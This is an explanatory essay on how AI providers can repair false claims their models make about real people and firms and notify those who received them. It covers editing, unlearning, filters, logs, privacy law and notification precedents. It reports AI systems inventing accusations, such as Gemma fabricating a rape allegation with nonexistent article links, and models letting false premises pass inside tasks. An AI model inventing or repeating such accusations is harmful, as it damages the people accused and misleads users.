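The average under realistic scoring was 38.5%. Much of the drop came from removing teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct beginning of the answer before asking for the next token. The right answer to the question about Stern is Horacio Coppola. If the edited model would have begun with "Mario", the tester replaces that with "Horacio" and then gives credit for "Coppola". The earlier tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, so they missed the false statements that GRACE and WISE often added after the right name. An edited assistant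 could pass those tests by writing "the firm has no convictions", even if it added a court date in the next sentence.

These results came from correcting one fact at a time, starting each time from the original model, but a provider would receive complaints continually. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in succession, the average success rate fell to about 10%. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* also applied 1,000 edits, and counted an edit as successful only if the model wrote the new answer and left out the old one. MEND succeeded on 1.8% of edits by this measure and 51.5% by a more lenient one, which requires only that the model assign the new answer a higher probability than the old.

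Newer work has not solved the problem. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for long series of edits and explains that older methods often fail when the model writes freely because one wrong token diverts everything after it. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) argues that even the more realistic tests measure only the surface of the text and can't show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

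Editing is also weak on questions related to the edited fact. An edit keyed to the roofing firm's name takes effect only when the name is in the text. If a customer asks which local roofers have been in court, the name doesn't appear until the model writes it, and naming the firm in that answer already suggests that it has been in court. Yang and colleagues did not test such related questions, so their figures don't include this kind of failure. They found that single edits rarely affected unrelated facts, but they cite other research in which editing seriously harmed a model's general abilities.

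The roofing firm's case also differs from most tests of model editing, which replace one short answer with another. The firm was never prosecuted, so there is no real event to substitute for the false one. The engineer would have to teach the model to say that there is no record of a prosecution, or to say nothing on the subject.

### Fine-tuning and unlearning

To correct the fraud claim by fine-tuning, engineers would write many questions about the firm, each with an accurate answer. Further training on these examples would adjust the model's parameters until it was likely to give those answers. Preparing and testing the correction takes days rather than months.

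Unlearning is further training meant to remove the effect of particular data. A simple version measures how badly the model predicts two sets of text, one to keep and one to forget, and then makes the following quantity as small as possible:

error on the text to keep − λ × error on the text to forget.

λ controls how hard the training pushes against the unwanted text. If it is too low, the model keeps making the claim, and if it is too high, the model may write nonsense about roofers in general. The method also needs a text to forget, and none exists if the model invented the prosecution. Engineers could use the model's own false answers instead, but that only teaches it what to avoid, and it may make a similar false claim, such as that there was a tax investigation.

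Extra training can make a model worse even when every training sentence is true. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained an open model further on accurate statements, then tested it on a general exam of 14,042 questions. Its score fell by about 4 percentage points after one round of training and by nearly 8 after another. A provider that tested only the model's answers about the roofing firm would miss this decline.

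Leaving the false claim out of further training doesn't reliably remove it either. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals for some countries and trained them for another 2,048 steps on text that didn't mention those countries. The number of test answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals worked much better when the researchers asked the models directly than when the models played a guessing game. Asked directly, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. In the game, a program with a fixed rule had to find a country's capital among eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital was one of four listed cities. The program found the capital 10.8% of the time with the corrected models, slightly worse than picking a card at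 random. It succeeded 88.4% of the time with models that had received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals.

The program chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the corrected models had not gone back to the old false claim. But their answers had become almost useless as clues, because they said yes to 50.1% of the questions where yes was right and to 49.0% of those where it was wrong. On 696 boards, the program picked the wrong card even though the model preferred the true capital in all five wordings of the factual question.

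This result comes from three runs on one model, and it varies with the circumstances. Models that had learned the true capitals alongside the false ones still scored 82.7% after correction. In tests on two other model families, the correction lowered the game scores of models that had never learned anything false, so the researchers could not tell how much of the loss came from the extra training.

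To test a repair, a provider should ask the model whether the roofing firm was ever prosecuted, and also make requests that don't mention the prosecution but could be affected by the false claim, such as asking for a shortlist of five local roofers for a large job. If the model keeps leaving the firm off the list without giving a reason, the owner is still losing customers and has less evidence for a complaint than before.

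### Retraining the whole model

The provider can remove the false documents from its training data and retrain the model from scratch. This is the remedy suggested by noyb's argument about hidden data, but for a large model it takes months and a great deal of money, and no provider would do it for one roofer. A more realistic option is to record the correction now and remove the false documents before training the next model, which the provider was going to build anyway.

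Documents containing the claim are hard to find, because a search for its exact words misses paraphrases and altered copies. Retraining is least effective against a claim the model invented, because the new model may learn the same association between roofers and fraud from data that contain nothing false. Retraining also changes the rest of the model, so the provider has to test it to learn whether new errors have replaced the old ones.

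### False claims that users bring with them

A repaired model may still repeat the claim when a user states it as fact in a request. A homeowner who read about the prosecution in March might return in June and ask for an email telling her insurer that she dropped the firm because of its fraud conviction.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 false statements, presenting each statement first on its own and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the statements on their own and 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the most robust of the eight, from 98.7% to 79.7%. Inside a task, each model let pass between 19% and 90% of the statements it had corrected on their own.

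The task instructions discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were partly following instructions. Each statement could also appear in up to ten versions of a task, which gave a model several chances to fail. The rates therefore probably overstate the risk in a single ordinary request, and newer models have since been released. But users do write "just give me the text, no comments", and a test made up of direct questions would have missed the problem.

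One open model assigned about equally low probabilities to the false words in both conditions, which suggests that it had detected the errors. Chen and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a statement and when it complied, then added that difference to its internal state as it wrote. This raised the share of errors it corrected in their test from zero to 58.2%. The adjustment needs no list of false claims, so a provider could apply it to every conversation, though at that rate more than two in five errors would still go uncorrected.

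In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model from Google to take back its own errors while it is still answering. Simple classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes and flag claims that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and training rewards good retractions and corrections.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from the model making fewer false claims after a correction appeared in its answer, 13 from the corrections and retractions themselves, and 10 from training that improved the model generally. The classifiers caught 56% of the false claims. The model corrected 22% of those it was alerted to, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest, so it properly corrected or retracted about a third of all its false claims. About 15%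 of the alerts were false alarms. The best results required the system to write 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim and choose among them, which takes extra computing time.

If the assistant wrote that the roofing firm had been prosecuted and withdrew the claim two lines later, the customer would see both the claim and the withdrawal. No other repair described here reaches someone who has already read the claim. This kind of correction would probably help most with invented accusations, where the model has some internal sign that it is guessing. There may be no such sign when the model has just copied a sentence from a web page.

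### Withdrawing the product

Google tried withdrawing a model in autumn 2025. Gemma is its family of open models, which developers can download and run on their own machines. When someone asked Gemma whether Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape, it generated a fictitious accusation and links to news articles that did not exist. After Blackburn complained, Google announced on 31 October that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. Gemma remained available through the API. According to VentureBeat, Google explained that AI Studio was for developers and that other people had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions.

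In a letter published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn writes that Google had called such outputs unavoidable in all language models and considered the removal sufficient. She objects that the removal did not affect the hundreds of applications into which developers had already built the same model. She also writes that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. Google counts downloads rather than people, and one developer can download a model many times, but her objection holds at a far lower number because nobody can recall a model from other people's computers.

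She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented the harm. A single answer can't prove that, but it does suggest that Google had safeguards in Gemini that it had left out of the other product.

Google soon offered a Gemma model on the website again. It launched the next version on 2 April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), and Google's *Gemma 4* lists AI Studio as a place for developers to try it. By the launch, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants.

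Withdrawing a system is quick, but it also deprives other users of it. Closing a general assistant because of one roofing firm would be absurd, but a provider can withdraw something much smaller. A search engine already shows no AI summary for many searches, and it could do the same for searches for the firm's name, showing only ordinary links. Customers would lose the convenience of a summary for one firm, and people who shared its name would lose very little.

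### Which repair suits which error

The right choice depends on where the claim came from.

| Repair | Invented by the model | Copied or misread from a source | Official until corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Good stopgap | Good stopgap | Good stopgap, if it lets accounts of the correction through |
| Added instruction | State the fact, or require a search | Tell the model which firm the source is about | Give the date and content of the correction |
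| Source correction | No source to correct | Best repair: exclude a false page, or label an accurate one | Best repair: refresh the stored copy |
| Knowledge editing | Possible but unreliable | Little use while the system still reads the page | Only for what the model learned in training |
| Fine-tuning | Possible, with a check for side effects | Little use while the system still reads the page | Only for what the model learned in training |
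| Unlearning | No document to forget | Only if the page was in the training data | Only if the old record was in the training data |
| Retraining | May invent the claim again | Helps if the new data leave out the page | Helps if the new data contain the corrected record |
| Withdrawal | Stops the product, not copies of the model | Stops the product, not the page | Stops the product, not old copies of the record |

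For the roofing firm, the provider can start with a filter that checks the meaning of answers, because this works before anyone knows where the claim came from. The filter should replace a blocked answer with an accurate one about the firm's services, so that the customer isn't left to draw her own conclusions from an error message.

To find the origin of the false claim, the engineers then need to run the 400 test questions with the filter off. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of the 32 false answers came with web search on and 2 with it off. That split would suggest that the claim came from a web page. If the page is a newspaper's accurate report about a different roofer, the provider should label the article with the right company and leave it available.

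The 2 answers without search suggest that the model also sometimes makes the claim on its own. An instruction to check the company register before mentioning any court case might be enough to stop this. If it isn't, the engineers should fine-tune the model, then test it with requests for shortlists and draft emails as well as direct questions. Before removing the filter, they should repeat the whole test with it off, because a clean result with the filter on may show only that the filter is working.

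## Using logs to find the people who were told

Repairing the assistant does not correct what it has already told about 240 customers, who read that the roofing firm was prosecuted. The provider can find these customers only through its logs, which record what users asked and what the system answered. To do this, it has to know which account each conversation belongs to and recognise the fraud claim, which is worded differently in each conversation.

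### What providers keep

How long a conversation survives depends on the product and the user's settings. The periods in this table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and two help pages for Claude, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

| Type of chat | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
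|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | Up to 30 days on business plans |

All three companies may keep chats longer for legal or security reasons. Google also keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. If a user lets Anthropic train models on her chats, it may keep them for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify her. These copies could show that a system made a false claim two years ago, but not which users to notify.

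People who use a chatbot without signing in are just as hard to reach. Google does not link their Gemini chats to an account, and according to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT users can save a signed-out chat only by logging in. The Gemini notice doesn't cover AI Overviews, where the false claims about James Keene and the German publishers appeared.

Businesses often choose how long their chats are kept. Google says an administrator can keep employees' Gemini chats for 3 months, 18 months, 3 years or indefinitely. When a company builds a product on a provider's model through its API, the provider usually deletes the logs after 30 days. Some companies have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing. If a home-repairs website used such a model to answer questions about local roofers, the provider might find the false claim in its API logs, but it could identify only the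 website. The website would have to identify the homeowner.

Anthropic has restricted zero retention. Since 9 June 2026, customers have had to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. The company has no comparable rule for finding people who received a false claim.

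### Recognising the claim

The easiest first step is to search the logs for conversations that mention the firm. The search should cover users' questions as well as the answers, because an answer may refer to the firm only as "the company". It should also include misspellings, former names and the directors' names. Even so, it would miss a customer who uploaded a photo of the firm's van and asked about the firm without naming it.

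Searching those conversations for exact words would miss reworded accusations, just as a word filter does. The provider can compare meanings instead by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, and the model's training makes the lists similar when the texts have similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

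cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the invented ones below have two. Each has a length of 1, so the cosine is a · b.

| Sentence | Embedding | Similarity to the claim |
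|---|---|---|
| "The firm was prosecuted for fraud." | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| "A court convicted them of cheating customers." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| "There is no record of any fraud prosecution." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| "A new roof takes about a week." | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the search finds the reworded accusation and excludes the sentence about the new roof. But it also returns the denial, because embeddings often capture a sentence's topic better than whether it asserts or denies a claim. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would remove the denial here, but in real logs it would also exclude some accusations.

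A language model or a person therefore has to read each match and use the scoring rules from the earlier tests to decide whether the answer told the customer about a prosecution. Embedding each sentence separately also helps, because one line about fraud may barely change the embedding of a long answer about prices.

To estimate how many false claims the search misses, the provider can add known examples to the logs. Of the 400 test answers, 32 contained the claim. If the search finds 29 of them, it catches about 90%. This estimate will be too high if real customers' conversations are messier than the test questions.

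### From 240 recipients to 173

Suppose the provider didn't log the chats of 20% of the 240 recipients. That leaves 192 recipients in the logs, and a search that identifies 90% of them finds 173. The search misses the other 19, so together with the 48 who aren't in the logs, 67 recipients remain unidentified.

The search also flags some conversations that do not contain the claim. If 20% of the 3,000 conversations went unlogged, the logs hold 2,400, of which 2,208 do not contain the claim. A false alarm rate of 1% adds 22 wrong matches to the correct ones, so the provider has 195 conversations to check. At a minute each, one person could read them all in an afternoon.

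Narrowing by name first keeps this job small. Suppose the provider skipped that step and ran the same search over 10 million conversations on all subjects. A 1% false alarm rate would produce about 100,000 wrong matches, and only about one match in 580 would be real. Reading the matches at a minute each would take one person most of a working year. A language model could do a first pass, but it would tend to make mistakes on the same confusing cases, such as a different roofer who really was prosecuted.

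Narrowing by name can also miss some recipients. If the name search misses 5% of the relevant conversations, the provider finds 164 recipients instead of 173. For a claim that names nobody, such as a wrong medicine dose, the provider could narrow by the name of the medicine, but would probably have many more conversations to check.

### Whether a provider can run such a search

The best public evidence on whether a large provider can search its logs comes from a copyright case against OpenAI. The New York Times and other publishers want to know how often ChatGPT has reproduced their articles. In May 2025, an OpenAI employee said under oath that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one.

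The publishers allege in a motion for sanctions that this was untrue (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say that by June 2023 OpenAI had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed, and had tools for searching such collections. They also say that OpenAI searched its API logs for examples of copied articles soon after the Times sued. The public version of the motion omits much of the testimony behind these allegations. OpenAI has described its limits on sharing logs as a way to protect users' privacy, according to a First Amendment news site at Middle Tennessee State University.

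Even if the publishers are right, copied articles are easier to find than a reworded accusation. A search for copied articles can compare answers with the original text and look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. An answer that copies three paragraphs of an article shares hundreds of n-grams with it. An accusation can be reworded so that no two consecutive words match, as in "convicted of cheating customers" and "prosecuted for fraud".

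The News Plaintiffs also say that OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage, and that it cannot search the compressed logs. Users can still open old chats in their accounts, but retrieving one person's chat is a different task from searching everyone's chats for a claim. If the roofing firm's provider stored its logs this way and began its search on day 91, it could search logs from only about the last 30 of the 90 days.

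Removing personal details can also make the search fail. Before OpenAI gave the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations in December 2025, it used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the redacted sample unusable. A second version had fewer redactions, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web domains, which hampered their searches. A filter that treats names as private could also remove the roofing firm's name. To find recipients, the provider would have to hide the customer's identity from reviewers while keeping the firm's name visible.

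### The case against keeping logs

Logs make it easier to meet the GDPR's duty to inform recipients, but the same law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. This principle, called data minimisation, is a strong objection to storing every conversation for years in case one turns out to contain a false claim. In the roofing example, 2,760 of the 3,000 conversations contain no such claim. Under Article 11, a company does not have to keep information that identifies people just to comply with the GDPR.

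People also seek logs for other purposes, such as evidence in lawsuits. On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang, who was handling evidence in the copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that the deleted chats were not relevant and that keeping everything was disproportionate to the case. She refused in an *Order* of 16 May. She had earlier raised the possibility that someone might use ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, hear about the lawsuit and delete their chats. If such users were more likely to delete their chats, the remaining ones would understate how often people got round the paywall.

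The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API use, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or zero-retention customers. In a June objection, OpenAI (2025) said that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. People who had deleted a chat and expected it to disappear within 30 days had no say. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the obligation ended on 26 September 2025, though the company still holds some data from April to September 2025. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs while the order was in force.

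OpenAI then proposed to search the sample of 20 million conversations for those that involved the publishers and hand over only the results. The judge rejected this, and in January 2026 a second judge upheld her decision, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI (2025) had objected that more than 99.99% of the chats were unrelated to the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 related ones. According to the publishers' motion, the second judge gave less weight to users' privacy partly because users had shared the conversations voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. By that reasoning, a provider that keeps chats longer to correct errors would also find it harder to withhold them from a court.

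Checking matches by hand means that strangers read private conversations. OpenAI already pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT chats and rate the answers, according to a 404 Media investigation described in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI first uses a filter to remove personal details, but acknowledges that it can miss some. Two users have since filed a proposed class action, saying that the company misled them about how private their chats were (*OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, Law360).

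A search for one claim needs much less reading. In the roofing example, a reviewer would read 195 extracts, which could show only the sentences about the firm, with a code in place of the customer's account. Anthropic applies similar controls to the logs it keeps from its most capable models. Staff can't read them by default, a small group of approved reviewers can open them only in cases such as a safety alert, and a tamper-proof record shows every access. A provider should also tell users beforehand that it may search their chats for errors. According to Constantin, the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that a company must tell people how it shares their data at the time it collects the data.

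A privacy promise may also fail when a company is sold. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to sell its assets. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. opposed the sale of users' data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Constantin puts the number of minors affected at 2.1 million (*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, 2026).

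The attorneys general said the company had promised never to sell this data. The company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer, as *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains. According to North Carolina's attorney general, the court ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale. Bot Mutiny says TechCrunch reported on 1 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was offering $10 million for the platform and nearly all its users' data.

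These objections apply most strongly to keeping chats longer than a provider does now, and less to searching chats that users have chosen to save. The provider already holds those saved chats, so it may be able to identify many recipients without storing more data.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Some of these are stand-alone systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, while others are parts of products that already have their own safety rules. The requirement does not cover a general chatbot answering questions about a roofer.

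Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify exactly what a log must contain, so a provider may be able to comply without storing the full text of every answer.

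A 2026 amendment, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these rules when it came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives the 2027 date.

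From then on, the logs could help in a case similar to the roofing example. Suppose an employer uses a high-risk AI tool to screen job applicants, and the tool states that a roofer was once prosecuted for fraud. If the logs contain the statement, the roofer could ask the employer within the next six months to look for it. A homeowner who got the same false statement from a general chatbot would have no such record.

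### Designs that need less data

OpenAI and Anthropic already normally keep API logs for only 30 days, and Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. When logs are kept this briefly, the number of recipients a search misses depends on how soon someone complains. Suppose the roofing firm's provider kept every log for only 30 days and the false answers were spread evenly over the 90 days. A search on day 91 would cover only the last 80 of the 240 recipients. With the same losses as before, it would find 58 of them and miss 182 of the 240. If the firm had complained on day 45 and the provider had blocked the claim that day, only 120 customers would have received it. The search would again find 58, so it would miss 62.

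A provider can improve on this by copying the relevant conversations when a credible complaint arrives and letting the rest expire. For the roofing firm, the provider would set aside the conversations that mention the firm, investigate, and then delete those that don't contain the claim. OpenAI's separate store for the Times case shows that a provider can keep some logs apart under tight access rules, though it held far more than one firm's conversations.

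A provider could also store only claims about named people and companies. After each answer, a second model would extract any serious factual claim about a person or company and record it with the date and the user's account number. The provider could then delete the rest of the conversation on its normal schedule. If the roofing firm later proved that nobody had prosecuted it, the provider could search for the firm's name and find the accounts that had received the claim. None of the retention policies from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cited here describes such a store.

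Nobody knows which claims are false when the system records them, so the store would fill up with true and false accusations, each linked to the person who had asked about it. A thief or a court could learn from the store that a homeowner had been asking about her neighbour's criminal record. The store would also miss the wrong medicine dose, because that claim isn't about a person.

The most private design would run the search on the user's own device. The provider would publish a list of corrections, and the app would download it, check the user's saved chats and show a notice if it found a match. Antivirus programs similarly compare files on a computer with a downloaded list of known threats. The provider would not need to learn which users had received the claim, and no reviewer would read their chats. The policies cited here don't mention this design either, though its main parts, such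 as embedding models small enough to run on a phone, are ordinary technology.

False alarms would be harder to control, because nobody would check a match before the notice appeared. If a user has 500 saved chats and the list has 1,000 corrections, the app makes 500,000 comparisons. Even an error rate of one in 100,000 would give her five false notices. Requiring the firm's name to appear in the chat would eliminate most of them, but if the names on the list were readable, anyone who opened it could see that an AI system had linked the roofing firm with fraud. The app could compare scrambled codes instead, but misspellings would then be harder to match, and anyone with a particular firm in mind could still scramble its name and check whether it was on the list.

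## Deciding whom to notify, and how

The roofing firm's provider has searched its logs, checked the matches, and found 173 customers who were told that the firm had been prosecuted. It now has to decide whether to write to them. Manufacturers face a similar decision when they learn that a product they have already sold is dangerous, and American lawyers have worked out a test for when a manufacturer should warn people.

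### The test for a warning after sale

The test is section 10 of the volume on product liability in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its restatements bind nobody until a court adopts them. Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. A reasonable seller would do so when all of these conditions hold:

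- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk to people or property.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Courts disagree about whether to adopt the test. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that New Hampshire would adopt it. A man was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car. The only warning was a sticker on the dashboard, out of sight of anyone riding on the back. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of a person killed in a similar fall had written to the manufacturer asking for a warning on the back, but the company lawyer who handled the letter apparently never passed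 it on. Chatbots raise both problems. The small warning under the text box is easy to miss, and Robby Starbuck's case against Google also involves letters sent to a legal department.

The Superior Court of Pennsylvania declined to adopt the test in *DeSantis v. Frick Co* (1999), partly because state law required a defect that existed at the time of sale. It added that the claim would have failed the test anyway, because there was no evidence that the manufacturer could have found the freezer's current users. The industrial freezer that killed a worker was almost 30 years old, the factory had changed hands, and a fire had destroyed most of the manufacturer's customer records.

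Under the official comments on section 10, a seller without records may owe no warning. Applied to AI, this rule would reward a provider for deleting its logs early. The comments reduce this problem by suggesting warnings through public media when a seller can't contact people directly and the risk is substantial.

Section 10 was written for products that injure people or damage property, so it probably doesn't require an AI provider to notify anyone about a false claim that made a roofer lose contracts. But its conditions are useful for deciding which false claims to send notices about.

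### A dose, a roofer and a film

The table shows how the conditions apply to three false claims: a wrong dose for a children's medicine, the roofing firm's supposed prosecution, and a wrong release date for a film.

| Condition | Medicine dose | Roofing firm | Film date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, substantial risk | A child could be poisoned or go untreated | The firm loses work, and homeowners reject a good roofer | Almost none |
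| Identifiable people who don't know | Harder to find, because the claim names nobody | 173 of 240 | Many will see the right date elsewhere |
| A warning they can act on | Yes, while they still have the medicine | Yes, until they hire someone else | Little to do |
| Enough harm to justify the burden | Yes, even for a public notice | Yes, for a private notice | No |

A provider usually learns of the risk from a complaint. Under the comments on section 10, sellers generally don't have to monitor every product in use, but a seller with good reason to suspect a serious risk may have to investigate. One credible report of a dangerous dose should therefore be enough for the provider to search its logs, whereas a wrong film date only needs to be fixed.

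How long a notice remains useful also varies. A parent may give the medicine within minutes, so many notices would arrive after the first dose, but they could still keep the parent from giving the same dose at the next fever. A homeowner usually takes longer to choose a roofer. Once she has signed with another firm, a notice can't win back the contract for the accused roofer, though it may stop her from repeating the accusation to her neighbours.

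The harm that a notice can do, for example by spreading the accusation, is a more serious concern than expense, which is rarely the main obstacle. An AI provider that has found the recipients can send 173 messages for almost nothing, whereas manufacturers may have to trace buyers over decades.

If another company stands between the provider and the recipients, both companies may have to act. The Pennsylvania court describes an earlier case, *Walton v. Avco*, in which an engine manufacturer told a helicopter manufacturer about a defective oil pump. The helicopter manufacturer didn't tell the owner, and a pilot and passenger died. The state's highest court ruled that the helicopter manufacturer had a duty to warn. A home-repairs website that built its product on the provider's model would be in the helicopter manufacturer's position.

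### Notices on social networks

Social networks have told large numbers of users that they had interacted with false or deceptive posts. In January 2018, Twitter (2018) announced that it was emailing 677,775 people in the United States about accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. They had followed one of the accounts, or liked or retweeted its posts, during the 2016 election period. By 31 January, the total had risen to about 1.4 million. It now included people who had replied to, quoted or mentioned the accounts, and people who had opted out of Twitter's emails, according to Engadget's *Twitter now says 1.4 million users interacted with Russian spam* (2018).

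Twitter sent the notices more than a year after the election and acknowledged that they would not reach everyone who had seen the posts. Because Twitter had suspended the accounts, recipients could no longer look up the posts on the site.

Facebook responded to the Russian campaign by building a tool that users had to find for themselves. It showed them whether they had liked a fake page but not whether they had seen or shared its posts, according to Newton in *Coronavirus misinformation is putting Facebook to the test*.

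During the pandemic, Facebook instead contacted users directly. Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) announced that the company would message people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful false posts about Covid-19 that it had since removed. According to Quartz's *Facebook aims to warn people exposed to misinformation*, the message was headed "Help Friends and Family Avoid False Information about COVID-19" and linked to the World Health Organization's list of common rumours. It didn't mention that the reader had engaged with a false post. The list covered 19 rumours at the time, so readers would have had to guess which one they had encountered.

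A Facebook product manager quoted by Android Community said users didn't understand why they were getting the message. In December 2020 the company replaced it with a personal notification. One example, reproduced by Social Media Today, began "We removed a post you liked that had false, potentially harmful information". Users who clicked on it saw a picture of the post, a reminder of how they had engaged with it, and the reason it was false.

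Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021) describes a harsher notice for people who had shared posts that fact-checkers later rated. The notice included the fact-checker's article and a warning that Facebook might move repeat offenders' posts lower in other people's feeds. People who got a false answer from a chatbot have done nothing wrong, so their notice shouldn't read like a reprimand.

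Since February 2023, X (formerly Twitter) has alerted people who replied to, liked or reposted a post that later received a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate (Digital Rights Monitor, *Twitter rolls out alerts for Community Notes*, 2023). The alert goes out only after users have rated the note helpful and the note has been visible for 24 hours (Engadget, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, 2026). The wait presumably avoids alerting people to a note that soon disappears, but it also gives them another day to repeat the claim. Engadget cites research on 237,180 annotated posts and their reposts, which found that the notes themselves often appeared too late to affect the most viral stage of a post's spread.

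In July 2026, Musk said that X would start sending these corrections as chat messages. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had begun testing its own alerts for posts with Community Notes in September 2025, according to *Meta adds new features to Community Notes fact checks* (Perez, 2025).

These notices mostly went to people who had reacted to a post or followed an account, not to those who had only seen a post. That makes sense on a site where people scroll past hundreds of posts a day. But a chatbot user has asked a question and waited for the answer, so a provider can reasonably notify everyone who got the false claim, although some will have only skimmed the answer.

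### What people do after an alert

Neither Twitter's post nor Rosen's gives the number of people who opened the notices. Better evidence on direct alerts comes from randomised trials of emails about retracted papers, which are papers a journal has formally withdrawn.

In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues began with 27 retracted clinical trials from one research group. They found 88 reviews and medical guidelines that had used these trials as evidence, and judged that removing them would probably change the findings of 45. They then sent emails about the 86 publications that had not yet been corrected. For each one, they randomly chose whether to write to one author or up to three, and whether to copy in the journal's editor. If nobody replied, they sent up to two more emails.

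They got replies about 44 of the 86 publications. Writing to three authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, but copying in the editor made little difference. A year later, only nine publications had been corrected, and writing to more people had not increased that number. According to The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers* (2023), 80% of the authors who replied were unsure how to proceed or didn't intend to amend their papers. Some thought the publication was too old, and others had no time to redo the analysis.

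RetractoBot, a much larger trial, tested whether emailing researchers who had cited a retracted paper would reduce later citations of it. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly assigned 7,958 retracted papers to an email group and 7,963 to a control group. They delivered 246,749 emails in early 2024, waited three months for papers already in press to appear, and then counted citations for a year. The average citation rate differed by −0.007 between the groups, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to 0.041, so the emails had no detectable effect.

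The recipients may still have acted on the emails, since the trial counted new citations by anyone, including researchers who had never cited the paper and so got no email. Of the 15,667 recipients who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions listed in their email. But the responses amount to only about 6% of the emails, and people surprised by the news may have been more likely to answer.

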